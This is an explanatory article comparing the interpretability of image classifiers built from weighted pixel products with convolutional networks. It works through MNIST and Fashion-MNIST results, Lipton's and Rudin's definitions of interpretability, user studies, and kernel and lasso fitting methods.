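# How interpretable are image classifiers built from named pixel products, compared with convolutional networks?

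## Image classifiers built from products of pixel values

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as scanned digits into the ten numerals. It is usually a convolutional network, a model with several layers in which most individual weights have no meaning a person could readily name. A simpler kind of classifier adds up pixel values and products of pixel values, each multiplied by its own weight. Every weight then belongs to a term one can write down, such as "pixel 3 times pixel 4". Some researchers contrast these classifiers with convolutional networks and call them interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can understand how they reach an answer. In 2020 four researchers went further and called their classifier "fully interpretable".

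### Images, scores and accuracy

A computer stores a grey image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. In the common 8-bit format the numbers run from 0 for black to 255 for white, and people who fit models often rescale them to between 0 and 1. Reading the grid row by row turns it into a list of numbers x1, x2, x3 and so on. An image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes a list of 784 numbers.

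Two public collections in this format serve as the standard test cases. MNIST (1998) contains handwritten digits, about half written by US Census Bureau employees and half by high-school students. Its makers scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of the image. By 2017 the best methods classified more than 99.7% of the digits correctly, which left little room to distinguish good methods from better ones. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) therefore built *Fashion-MNIST*, a harder set in the same format, from the catalogue of Zalando, the online clothes shop where they worked. It shows 70,000 products in ten classes (T-shirts, trousers, pullovers, dresses, coats, sandals, shirts, sneakers, bags and ankle boots). They took a front-view thumbnail of each product, trimmed the margins, shrank the longer side to 28 pixels, centred the garment and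 inverted the brightness to make the background dark. They left out white products because these hardly stood out from the background.

Each collection has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both are small and old by current standards, but researchers still use them to test unusual kinds of models. For example, *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) uses both, with the same split, to test a quantum learning architecture.

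The centring matters for any classifier that assigns weights to particular pixels. A weight on the pixel in row 14, column 14 is useful only if that pixel tends to fall on the same part of the digit or garment across images.

These classifiers compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. Researchers use labeled training images to choose the weights. Training accuracy is the share of those images that the finished classifier labels correctly, and test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among images not used to choose the weights. Test accuracy is the one that matters, because a model with enough weights can reproduce the training labels and still do poorly on new images.

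### Monomials and coefficients

A monomial is a product of pixel values, such as x3, x3·x4 or x3 squared. Its degree is the number of pixel factors in it, so x3 has degree 1 and the other two have degree 2. A pixel polynomial is a classifier whose score for each class is a weighted sum of listed monomials, usually plus a constant. Its degree is the highest degree among those monomials. A coefficient is the weight on one monomial in the score of one class.

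Suppose the score for "sneaker" were 0.2 + 1.5·x3 − 0.8·x3·x4. An image with x3 = 1 and x4 = 0.5 would score 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.3. If x4 rose to 1, the score would fall to 0.9. Pixel 3 adds less to the score when pixel 4 is bright, and a weighted sum of single pixels cannot express this dependence.

Such a model is linear in its coefficients but nonlinear in the pixel values. Doubling every coefficient, including the constant, doubles the score for a given image, whereas doubling every pixel value with the coefficients fixed quadruples the product x3·x4. Linearity in the coefficients makes fitting simple in principle. One first computes all the monomials for every training image, then adds them as extra columns to the table of pixel values and runs an ordinary linear regression on the enlarged table. Statisticians call this polynomial regression.

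### Four pixels

A four-pixel image is enough to show what products add. Call the top pixels a and b and the bottom pixels c and d, where each is either on (1) or off (0). Two of the possible pictures are diagonals (a and d on, or b and c on), and two others are rows (a and b on, or c and d on). The task is to score both diagonals higher than both rows.

No weighted sum of single pixels can do it. Write the score as w0 + wa·a + wb·b + wc·c + wd·d, with any weights whatever. The diagonals then score

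w0 + wa + wd and w0 + wb + wc,

and the rows score

w0 + wa + wb and w0 + wc + wd.

The scores of the two diagonals add up to 2·w0 + wa + wb + wc + wd, and so do the scores of the two rows. If a cutoff separated the classes, with both diagonals above it and both rows below it, the diagonals would have the larger total, so no such cutoff exists. Each pixel is on in exactly one diagonal and one row, so learning only that a is on leaves the two classes equally likely. A weighted sum can classify at most three of the four pictures correctly. For example, the score a + b with a cutoff of one half misclassifies only the top row.

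Two products settle the matter. The score ad + bc, short for a·d + b·c, separates the pictures exactly:

| Picture | a | b | c | d | ad | bc | ad + bc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, a and d on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal, b and c on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top row, a and b on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom row, c and d on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

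When pixels are only on or off, the product ad works like a logical "and". It is 1 when a and d are both on, and 0 otherwise. With shades of grey, the product can also take values in between. A diagonal at half brightness has a = d = 0.5 and scores 0.25, compared with 1 at full brightness. The graph of score against brightness is a parabola, which is the simplest example of how the score curves as pixel values change.

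The adding-up argument is a special case of a more general argument about perceptrons, units that compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. The lecture notes *Now we consider why we don’t use Perceptrons* present the general argument for patterns that slide across an image and re-enter on the opposite side. If two patterns have the same number of on pixels and each appears in every position, then every pixel is on equally often for both patterns. The weighted sums over all positions therefore have the same total for both, so no threshold can separate the patterns. On the four-pixel grid, sliding a diagonal one step sideways produces the other diagonal, and sliding the top row down one step produces the bottom row.

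In real images of digits and garments, single pixels do carry some information about the class. The benchmark by Xiao and colleagues included support vector classifiers, which place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest training images. The best version limited to weighted sums of single pixels reached a test accuracy of 92.9% on MNIST and 83.9% on Fashion-MNIST. The best version with a polynomial kernel, which brings in products of pixels without listing them one by one, reached 97.8% and 89.1%. Products therefore raised accuracy by about five percentage points on each set, a real gain but far smaller than the all-or-nothing difference in the four-pixel task.

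### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network starts from the same pixel values. Its first layer consists of filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. The network slides each filter over the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each filter produces a new grid of numbers, and the next layer's filters slide over those grids. After the last convolutional layer, one or more further weighted sums give the class scores. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of pixels, with the limits just described. Researchers find the weights by gradient descent. They start from random values, measure the error on a batch of training images, change every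 weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeat.

A tiny network of this type can solve the four-pixel task too. Give it two filters as large as the image, one with weight 1 on a and d and the other with weight 1 on b and c. Subtract 1 from each sum and replace negative results with zero. The two outputs are

h1 = max(0, a + d − 1) and h2 = max(0, b + c − 1),

and the score h1 + h2 is 1 for both diagonals and 0 for both rows, just like ad + bc. (The two models are still different functions. A diagonal at half brightness scores 0.25 in the polynomial and 0 in the network.)

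The weights inside the two filters still correspond to pixels. The weights in the final sum multiply h1 and h2, so interpreting them requires working out what h1 and h2 respond to. That is quick in this example, but in a network of ordinary size, a weight in the third layer multiplies a number that mixes many second-layer outputs, each of which mixes first-layer outputs, with a nonlinear step at each layer. No single pixel or pixel product corresponds to that weight. Even first-layer weights are tied less directly to specific pixels than the weights in a pixel polynomial, because the same filter passes over the whole image. Each weight belongs to a relative position, such as the upper left corner of a patch, rather than to a fixed pixel such as pixel 3.

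In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss et al. (2021) note that researchers often display first-layer filters as pictures, because those weights connect directly to the image's colour values, but rarely look at the weights of later layers. Anyone with the model can read those later weights, but it is hard to determine what their inputs and outputs represent. Voss et al. compare the task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, where the analyst has all the instructions but must supply the variable names.

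### The claim of 2020

Emschwiller, Gamarnik and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks and Polynomial Regression. Demystifying the Overparametrization Phenomena*, fitted pixel polynomials to both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In its general form their model gives each class a score

Σ q(α) · x1^α1 · x2^α2 · … · xd^αd,

where d is the number of pixels, α records how many times each pixel occurs as a factor, q(α) is the coefficient of that monomial, and the sum runs over all monomials up to a chosen degree. They chose degree 2, fitted a separate set of coefficients for each of the ten classes, and let the highest score decide; test accuracy came out three to four percentage points below that of a small convolutional network.

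The paper is mainly about overparametrisation, and interpretability is a side issue. The puzzle is that a network can have far more weights than there are training images, fit all of those images perfectly, and still do well on new ones. Emschwiller and colleagues propose an alternative to the common explanation that gradient descent favours well-behaved solutions among the many that fit. They consider a "teacher" network that generates the labels and a "student" network, possibly much wider, that reproduces every label in a sample. A polynomial can approximate either network, and the degree it needs depends on the number of layers and the desired precision, but not on the width. If there is enough data to determine such a polynomial, the student must also nearly match the teacher on new inputs, regardless of how its weights were found.

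The theorems require a sample size that grows doubly exponentially with the number of layers, which the paper acknowledges is poor scaling. The proofs also assume that the input values are independent of one another, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not. The experiments on digits and clothes tested whether a polynomial of very low degree still does well on real images.

Emschwiller and colleagues discuss interpretability only briefly. In the introduction, they write that the coefficients are "amenable to easy interpretation" and that neural networks offer no such interpretation. After the accuracy results, they describe their method as comparable with sophisticated deep networks, conceptually simple and "fully interpretable". They define neither phrase. Their experiments measure accuracy and resistance to noise, and the section reporting them shows no fitted coefficients, so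 readers have no worked interpretation to examine.

Emschwiller (2020) gave the idea more prominence in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Understanding neural network sample complexity*, whose full title includes the phrase "interpretable convergence-guaranteed deep learning with polynomial regression". Emschwiller claims in the abstract that the method is more interpretable than existing approaches, which is easier to defend than calling it "fully" interpretable. Outside this group, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan draw the same contrast in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, where they call their own polynomial models "inherently-interpretable" and count deep neural networks among the uninterpretable methods.

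The claim is attractive because each coefficient can be interpreted on its own. In the four-pixel example, the coefficient of ad is the amount that this product adds to the score when a and d are both fully on. A weight in the third layer of a network can't be interpreted so directly. But a degree-2 polynomial on 784 pixels can have more than 300,000 coefficients per class, and a person who could name every one of them might still be unable to explain why the model classified a particular coat as a shirt. Whether such a model counts as interpretable depends on how the term is defined.

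## What 'fully interpretable' can mean

Papers on machine learning often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several different ideas, and that a claim about interpretability means little until its author specifies which one. Emschwiller and colleagues did not define "fully interpretable", so we have to check which of the possible meanings a pixel polynomial satisfies.

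Lipton distinguishes transparency from post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how a model works, and it can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or the training procedure (algorithmic transparency). Post-hoc explanation is extra information produced after training, such as a map of the pixels that most affected an answer. The claim that pixel polynomials are fully interpretable is about transparency, because it rests on the model's own coefficients.

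Two models will serve as test cases. The small one has four terms and works on the four-pixel images:

ad + bc − ab − cd.

It gives both diagonals a score of 1 and both rows a score of −1. The large classifier is hypothetical and sorts 28-by-28 images into ten classes using 30,000 monomials, nearly all of them products of two neighbouring pixels. Each class has its own coefficient for each monomial, making 300,000 coefficients in total. Emschwiller and colleagues also used only products of nearby pixels, to limit the number of terms.

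### Reproducing the output by hand

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The small model is simulatable because it needs only four multiplications and three additions or subtractions. A reader can also factor the score into (a − c)(d − b), which is positive when one column gets darker from top to bottom while the other gets brighter, as in a diagonal pattern.

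The large model needs 30,000 multiplications to form the products. Applying the coefficients then takes another 30,000 multiplications and 30,000 additions per class, for a total of 630,000 operations. At five seconds each, one image would take a person 875 hours, or about 22 working weeks. Any product that contains a black pixel is zero, so if a black background fills four-fifths of the image, roughly a fifth of the terms remain and the work takes a little over four weeks. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but nobody would consider a month per image reasonable.

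He concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The four-pixel task supports this, since the tiny network with two filters takes seven operations to score a picture, the same number as the four-term polynomial.

### What a term refers to

A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Size does not count against a model here, so a large pixel polynomial has its best chance of being interpretable in this sense. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method to whichever of Lipton's three senses fits it best. They put linear and polynomial regression under decomposability, and reserved simulatability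 for decision trees and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. They warn that there is no consistent way to directly compare interpretability across such different types of model.

All of their datasets were tables, in which a column holds the same kind of thing in every row, such as a patient's age. A pixel is only a place in the image, and different things can appear there. For example, the term "row 14, column 10 times row 14, column 11" is large when two neighbouring spots a little left of the centre are both bright. Those spots may lie on the left side of the ring in a narrow handwritten 0, but inside the hole in a wide one. They may fall on the sleeve of a narrow coat, but on the front of a wide one. Centring the images lines up whole digits and garments but not their parts. The term's single coefficient is therefore a compromise between the different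 things that appear at that place, and the reader can't tell from the term's name what they are. The small model avoids this problem only because its pictures consist of just four places.

It is debatable whether this disqualifies pixels as inputs. Lipton requires each input to be meaningful by itself, and he counts raw inputs as meaningful. He lists them as an advantage of deep networks, since linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a network's accuracy. A pixel polynomial does fairly well by this standard because it starts from raw pixels and only multiplies them. "Both of these spots are bright" plainly describes what a term computes, but it does not explain why two bright spots should count as evidence for a coat. Someone who asks why the model chose "coat" presumably wants that explanation.

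The weights can also be hard to interpret. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. A pixel's coefficient likewise depends on the other pixels and products in the model, and it may be large simply because the pixel cancels noise in another.

### What the training procedure finds

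Linear models have their clearest advantage in algorithmic transparency. Lipton points out that researchers understand the shape of a linear model's error surface and can prove that training reaches a unique solution, even on data they have not yet seen. In 2016 he found no such guarantee for deep networks, only training methods that work well in practice. A pixel polynomial is linear in its coefficients, so when it is fitted by least squares, every local minimum of its error surface is also a global minimum, whether it has four terms or 30,000. The solution is unique only if no term's values on the training data are a linear combination of the other terms' values.

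According to Lipton, the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is uncontroversial only when it refers to the training procedure. A linear model loses simulatability if it has too many inputs, and decomposability if its inputs are too heavily processed.

### The case for models that need no explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building models that people can understand from the start. She criticizes the use of a second model to explain a black box, which is a model that is secret or too complicated to follow. She argues that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead of the black box.

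She also rejects the belief that understandable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors as input. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences performed about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the models revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved performance much more. She also argues on theoretical grounds that many different models can often fit a finite dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and that a large and varied set of such models probably includes one that people can understand.

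Rudin's writing about images suggests that a pixel polynomial is not a good example of an interpretable model, even if its accuracy comes within a few percentage points of a convolutional network's. She holds that each field needs its own definition of interpretability. For tables, it often means having few terms, because people can handle only about seven things at once. For images, she writes, "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". She starts instead from how experts explain a visual judgement to each other, often by pointing to parts of the picture. Her group has built neural networks that similarly compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the weighted similarities.

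In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues define a "fully interpretable" model as one in which a person can understand the entire calculation. Their examples are decision trees and linear models with few terms. For continuous measurements such as medical records, they recommend sums of simple functions with at most pairwise interactions. For raw images, they recommend neural networks designed to have interpretable internal parts, or models that compare new images with stored examples. They ask whether anyone would find a classifier of natural images interpretable if it used only a few pixels. By their definition, the 30,000-term polynomial is not fully interpretable, and reducing it to a handful of pixels would not make it so.

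A pixel can be useful on its own, at least for centred digits, as the accuracy of single-pixel sums on MNIST shows. But a useful pixel can still fall on different parts of the object in different images. Even Dubey and colleagues, who call polynomials inherently interpretable, recommend their models for tabular data and for problems in which a network first translates the image into named concepts.

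Rudin considers post-hoc explanations unreliable and often misleading, while Lipton thinks they can be useful and that deep networks have some advantages there. Neither position supports calling a very large linear model transparent as a whole. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) describes the interpretability of sums as a founding assumption of the field. It reports that the difficulty of computing explanations for additive models depends strongly on the type of input, a variation it did not find for decision trees or neural networks.

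### What people can do with a transparent model

Experiments can test some of this directly. In the largest, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. Everyone got the same apartments and, for nearly all of them, the same model predictions, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

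The first of the four experiments had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each of the four groups and in a fifth group that had no model. After ten practice apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for twelve new ones. Those who saw two inputs with their coefficients guessed most accurately. Those who saw eight, still far fewer than the 300,000 at issue here, were the least accurate, even compared with people who saw no coefficients. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

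Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who could not. This happened in the first, second and fourth experiments, but not in the third, where people wrote down their own estimate of every price before they saw the model. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the odd mix of rooms removed the difference, and the researchers suspect that the coefficients had overloaded people with information. The researchers had themselves used the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would misprice, so the coefficients helped specialists look for failures even though they hindered members of the public who were pricing an apartment.

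Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability more literally in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network, with two to five inputs. The worksheets broke the arithmetic of the regression and the network into steps. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new answer without providing a new worksheet. Random guessing would get half the answers right on either task.

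| Model | Correct by hand | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Small neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Of the three models, logistic regression is the closest to a pixel polynomial. People did better with it than with the network on the hand calculation, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The difference was clearer after the input changed, when people using the network did no better than guessing. Even with logistic regression, a weighted sum of at most five inputs, fewer than half got both answers right.

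Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only the networks in their study were that large, though, so the cause could be the type of model rather than its size. A polynomial with four products and ten classes already takes 84 operations by the simple count used above, and it would take more by their count, which includes steps such as looking up a value.

Length is also the main problem in a survey by Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They collected 334 responses, with eight multiple-choice questions each, about 1,000 computer-generated formulas. Half of the questions asked for a formula's output or its graph. The others asked how the formula behaves as one variable moves through a range, for example whether it stays bounded. The researchers multiplied the share of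 correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a rule to the result:

interpretability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2·s − 0.5·n − 3.4·m − 4.5·k,

where s is the number of symbols (variables, constants and operations), n the number of operations, m the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines, and k the number of times one of those acts directly on another.

A pixel polynomial contains only multiplication and addition, so m and k are zero. Each new product of two pixels adds a coefficient, two variables and three operations, which lowers the estimate by 2.7 points. The estimate is 68% for a constant plus four products and reaches zero at about 29 products. That last figure should not be taken literally, because the survey formulas were short and the rule, based on 73 data points, has an average error of 26%. Still, the small penalty for basic arithmetic suggests that products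 are easy to read one at a time.

Newer experiments ask people to predict a model's output without doing its arithmetic. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people read plots of how each input affects the output under stated conditions. They answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly, but the 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert answered only 65.4% correctly on the comparison tasks. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) applies the idea to a classifier of bird photographs. People see an explanation and choose a species, and the researchers count how often the choice matches the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. This measure would also work for a pixel polynomial, because people would not have to add up its 30,000 terms. Asking people whether an explanation seems good cannot replace this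 kind of test, because in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which tested five methods on text and tables, such ratings did not predict whether an explanation helped people predict the model's output.

None of these experiments gave people a pixel polynomial. The hand-calculation study used artificial data and the formula survey used abstract variables, so both measured whether people could follow the arithmetic, not whether the inputs meant anything to them. These tests therefore favor pixel polynomials, whose arithmetic is easier to understand than the meaning of their inputs.

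### A checklist

Someone who has built a pixel polynomial can ask the following questions about both it and a convolutional network trained on the same images.

1. Can a person reproduce the output by hand? Fix a time limit, hand over an image and the coefficients, and count the correct scores.
2. Does each term mean something? Mark the term's pixels on fifty images of one class and ask people what part of the object lies there. If the answers vary, the term names only a place.
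3. Is the fit unique? Look for a different set of coefficients that fits the training data equally well by the same criterion.
4. Does the reading predict behaviour on new images? Write down what the coefficients imply for a particular change to unseen images, then run the model and compare. Someone who has seen only the model's answers should make the same predictions, as a baseline.
5. Can an error be found from it? Plant one, such as a small white square in the corner of every training image of a coat, and see whether a reader who does not know about it can find it.

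## Choosing the pixel products and fitting their coefficients

Anyone who builds a pixel polynomial has to choose its degree and which products to include, then find a coefficient for each product. These choices determine how many terms a reader must interpret and whether an ordinary computer can fit the model.

### How many products there are

The number of possible terms grows very quickly with the degree. An image of n pixels has C(n + d, d) monomials up to degree d, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of m. This formula, which *Evaluating the accuracy of the dynamic mode decomposition* (2017) gives for a kernel built from the same monomials, counts the constant and powers such as x3 squared. For 784 pixels, leaving out the constant, the numbers are:

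| Terms listed | Coefficients per class |
|---|---|
| Single pixels | 784 |
| Single pixels and products of two different pixels | 307,720 |
| The same, plus the square of each pixel | 308,504 |
| All monomials up to degree 3, powers included | 80,931,144 |

Ten classes need ten times as many coefficients. With 60,000 images and four bytes per number, the table of training data takes up about 74 gigabytes for the single pixels and pairs, and more than 19 terabytes for the monomials up to degree 3.

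The squares add few products, but they let the score rise and then fall as one pixel gets brighter and the others stay fixed, instead of changing along a straight line. If pixels are only on or off, squares are useless, because 0 squared is 0 and 1 squared is 1. Emschwiller and colleagues account for this in their general model by limiting each pixel's exponent to one less than the number of values a pixel can take.

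### Products of neighbouring pixels

Emschwiller and colleagues left squared terms out of their degree-2 experiment, but the remaining 307,720 terms were still too many for a personal computer. Least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error, normally requires a table comparing every term with every other, which here would have almost 95 billion entries.

They therefore kept a product only if both of its pixels fit in a 3 by 3 window. A pixel away from the border shares such a window with 24 others, so this rule discards more than 97% of the pairs. They report 18,740 remaining features, exactly twice the number of distinct pixels and pairs that the rule allows. This matters for whether the coefficients are unique. The method, which they call a "convolutional" version of regression, resembles a convolutional network only in its use of a small window. Each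 pair of pixels has its own coefficient, and no weights are shared across the image.

As a second shortcut, they drew 1,000 training images at random, fitted a separate regression for each of the ten classes, repeated this 50 times, and averaged the 50 sets of coefficients. The averaged model is still a single polynomial, and because the score is linear in the coefficients, its score for any image is exactly the average of the 50 models' scores. Each batch had far fewer images than features, so many sets of coefficients would have fitted it equally well. The batches totalled 50,000 images, close to the 60,000 available, and the procedure took 26 minutes.

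The small convolutional network used for comparison trained for 27.5 minutes. It had two convolutional layers, each followed by a step that replaces negative numbers with zero and a step that rescales the outputs. After these came an ordinary layer of 1,000 units. Training passed over the images ten times in batches of 100.

| Test accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel polynomial | 95.94% | 87.11% |
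| Small convolutional network | 99.03% | 90.80% |
| Best published result they cite | 99.79% | 96.35% |

The polynomial's accuracy was three to four percentage points below the network's on both datasets, but the relative difference in errors was much larger on the digits. The polynomial misclassified 406 of the 10,000 test digits, about four times as many as the network's 97. On the clothes, it misclassified 1,289 images, or 40% more than the network's 920.

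The small window and the small batches may both have lowered accuracy, so these results may understate how well degree 2 can do. In the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, the polynomial-kernel classifier, which also uses products of distant pixels, did better on both sets. Emschwiller and colleagues expected a higher degree to improve their results.

They also tested both models on damaged images. In one test they added normally distributed noise with mean zero to every pixel and cut off the results at 0 and 1. On MNIST the network was more accurate up to a standard deviation of 0.3, and the polynomial was more accurate beyond that. On Fashion-MNIST the difference in robustness was even larger. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is heavy enough that, after negative values are cut off, a black background becomes speckled grey with an average brightness of about 0.12.

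The other test blackened a rectangle placed at random near the middle of the image. On MNIST, the network did better until the rectangle covered 55 pixels, about 7% of the image, and the polynomial did better with larger rectangles. On Fashion-MNIST, the polynomial did worse at every size.

Emschwiller and colleagues say the polynomial is robust to noise because it is simple, but they did not test that explanation. Averaging 50 fits could also have helped, since it smooths out the peculiarities of each batch. They compared the polynomial with only one network and do not report training that network on noisy images. The result for black rectangles is easier to relate to the form of the model, because blackening a pixel sets every monomial that contains it to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In a network, the edge of the rectangle can also set off filters that respond to edges. But this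 does not explain why the polynomial never caught up with the network on the images of clothes.

None of these tests involved interpreting a coefficient, so they are evidence that the polynomial is a usable classifier, but not that people can understand it.

### Fitting every product without listing any

A polynomial kernel makes it possible to fit all the products, including those of distant pixels, without ever building the long table. A kernel is a function that takes two images and returns one number. The degree-2 version is

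k(x, z) = (1 + x·z)²,

where x·z means multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. Multiplying out the square gives

1 + 2·Σ xi·zi + Σ xi²·zi² + 2·Σ xi·xj·zi·zj,

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different pixels. Every monomial up to degree 2 appears, once for each image. Computing the kernel takes 784 multiplications, 784 additions and one squaring, although it covers more than 300,000 terms.

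A kernel classifier compares a new image x with the training images z1, z2 and so on, and adds up the results:

score(x) = α1·k(x, z1) + α2·k(x, z2) + …

*Sparse Hierarchical Regression with Polynomials* (2017) presents a standard theorem that lets us solve polynomial regression for one weight α per training image in each class, instead of for the coefficients. The fit needs a table that compares the training images with each other, so for 60,000 images it has 3.6 billion entries, whatever the polynomial's degree.

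The pixel coefficients are still there. Substituting the expansion into the score and collecting the terms gives

- for xi: twice the sum of α·zi over the training images,
- for xi squared: the sum of α·zi²,
- for xi·xj: twice the sum of α·zi·zj.

The coefficient of a product is twice the sum of the contributions from all training images. Each image contributes the product of the same two pixels, multiplied by that image's α, so an image in which either pixel is black contributes nothing.

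The four-pixel task is small enough to do this by hand. Use the two diagonals and the two rows as training images, with a target score of 1 for diagonals and −1 for rows. The kernel is 9 between a picture and itself, 1 between the two diagonals or the two rows, and 4 between a diagonal and a row. Weights of ½ for the diagonals and −½ for the rows then fit exactly; for example, the first diagonal scores ½·(9 + 1 − 4 − 4) = 1. The full score is

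½·[(1 + a + d)² + (1 + b + c)² − (1 + a + b)² − (1 + c + d)²].

When we multiply out the squares, the constants, single pixels and squared pixels cancel, leaving ad + bc − ab − cd. This is the four-term model from the discussion of simulatability, so the kernel version and the polynomial are the same function.

For real images, recovering the coefficients takes longer but is still practical at degree 2, with about 18 billion pixel products to add up per class. At degree 3 there are 80.9 million coefficients per class, each a sum over as many as 60,000 images. *Sparse Hierarchical Regression with Polynomials* describes such a calculation as potentially daunting because of the number of coefficients alone. It offers a summary that can be computed efficiently, which gives, for each input, the overall size of all the coefficients whose monomials contain it (the square root of the sum of their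 squares). Applied to images, this would rank the pixels by importance, but it would not show which products they take part in or whether those products count for or against the class. Some kernels, such as the exponential kernel, contain infinitely many monomials, so their coefficients cannot all be listed.

The kernel also affects the coefficients, because kernel methods usually penalise large coefficients and the kernel determines how heavily each type of term is penalised. *High Dimensional Model Representation as a Glass Box in Supervised Machine Learning* (2018) derives these penalties for the general form (γ·x·z + c)^d. At degree 2, with γ and c both equal to 1, the penalty on a squared pixel's coefficient is twice that on an equal coefficient for a product of two different pixels. Raising c from 1 to 100 makes the penalty on single-pixel coefficients a hundred times smaller relative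 to the penalty on product coefficients, so the fit will tend to rely more on single pixels. Two people who fit the same images with different values of c can therefore get different coefficients, and should report c along with them.

To exclude squared inputs, *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (2016) subtracts them, leaving a kernel that contains only products of different inputs. At degree 2, this kernel is half the difference between (x·z)² and Σ xi²·zi². Adding x·z brings back the single pixels and gives exactly the 307,720 terms that were too many for Emschwiller and colleagues to fit directly.

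*Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (2026) rewrites a fitted support vector classifier exactly as a sum of orthogonal polynomials, and proves that each fitted function has only one set of coefficients in those polynomials. Other functions may still fit the same data, and a given function has different coefficients when written in ordinary pixel products.

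### Keeping only a few products

A kernel fit usually gives nearly every product a coefficient other than zero, which leaves a reader with some 300,000 of them per class. The lasso is a fitting method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It minimises

½·(sum of squared errors) + λ·(sum of the absolute values of the coefficients),

where λ is a number the user chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer terms in the model.

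The four-pixel task shows what the penalty does when the candidate products are ad, bc, ab and cd and the targets are again 1 and −1. Each picture switches on exactly one product, so ordinary least squares gives that product its picture's target as a coefficient. The lasso moves each coefficient towards zero by λ. With λ = 0.2 the result is 0.8·(ad + bc − ab − cd), and with λ = 1 all four coefficients are zero. A product whose least-squares coefficient was only 0.1 would be dropped at λ = 0.2. The remaining coefficients are smaller than those that would fit the data best, so they are not direct estimates of how much each product matters.

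*A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2012) calls this method the "all-pairs lasso" when it is applied to all single inputs and all pairwise products. The paper adds a restriction that many statisticians favour, allowing a product into the model only if both of its inputs (or, in a weaker version, at least one) also appear as single terms.

Their main argument is that a product without its single terms gives zero a special meaning. For pixels, this can be checked by turning a picture into its negative, as the makers of Fashion-MNIST did with their photographs. Replacing every pixel value x by 1 − x turns the score ad + bc into

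2 − a − b − c − d + ad + bc.

The model now needs all four single pixels, although the pictures contain the same information as before. Whether a product can be used without its single pixels therefore depends on which end of the brightness scale is called zero. For handwriting, though, this choice is not arbitrary, because zero means "no ink".

Bien and colleagues also cite the statistician David Cox, who held that inputs with large effects of their own are more likely to take part in important products. Their method therefore limits the total size of the products involving an input according to the size of that input's own effect. The diagonals and rows are a counterexample to Cox's idea, because no pixel there is informative about the class by itself. Discarding pixels that are useless on their own would therefore remove all the pixels needed to form the products.

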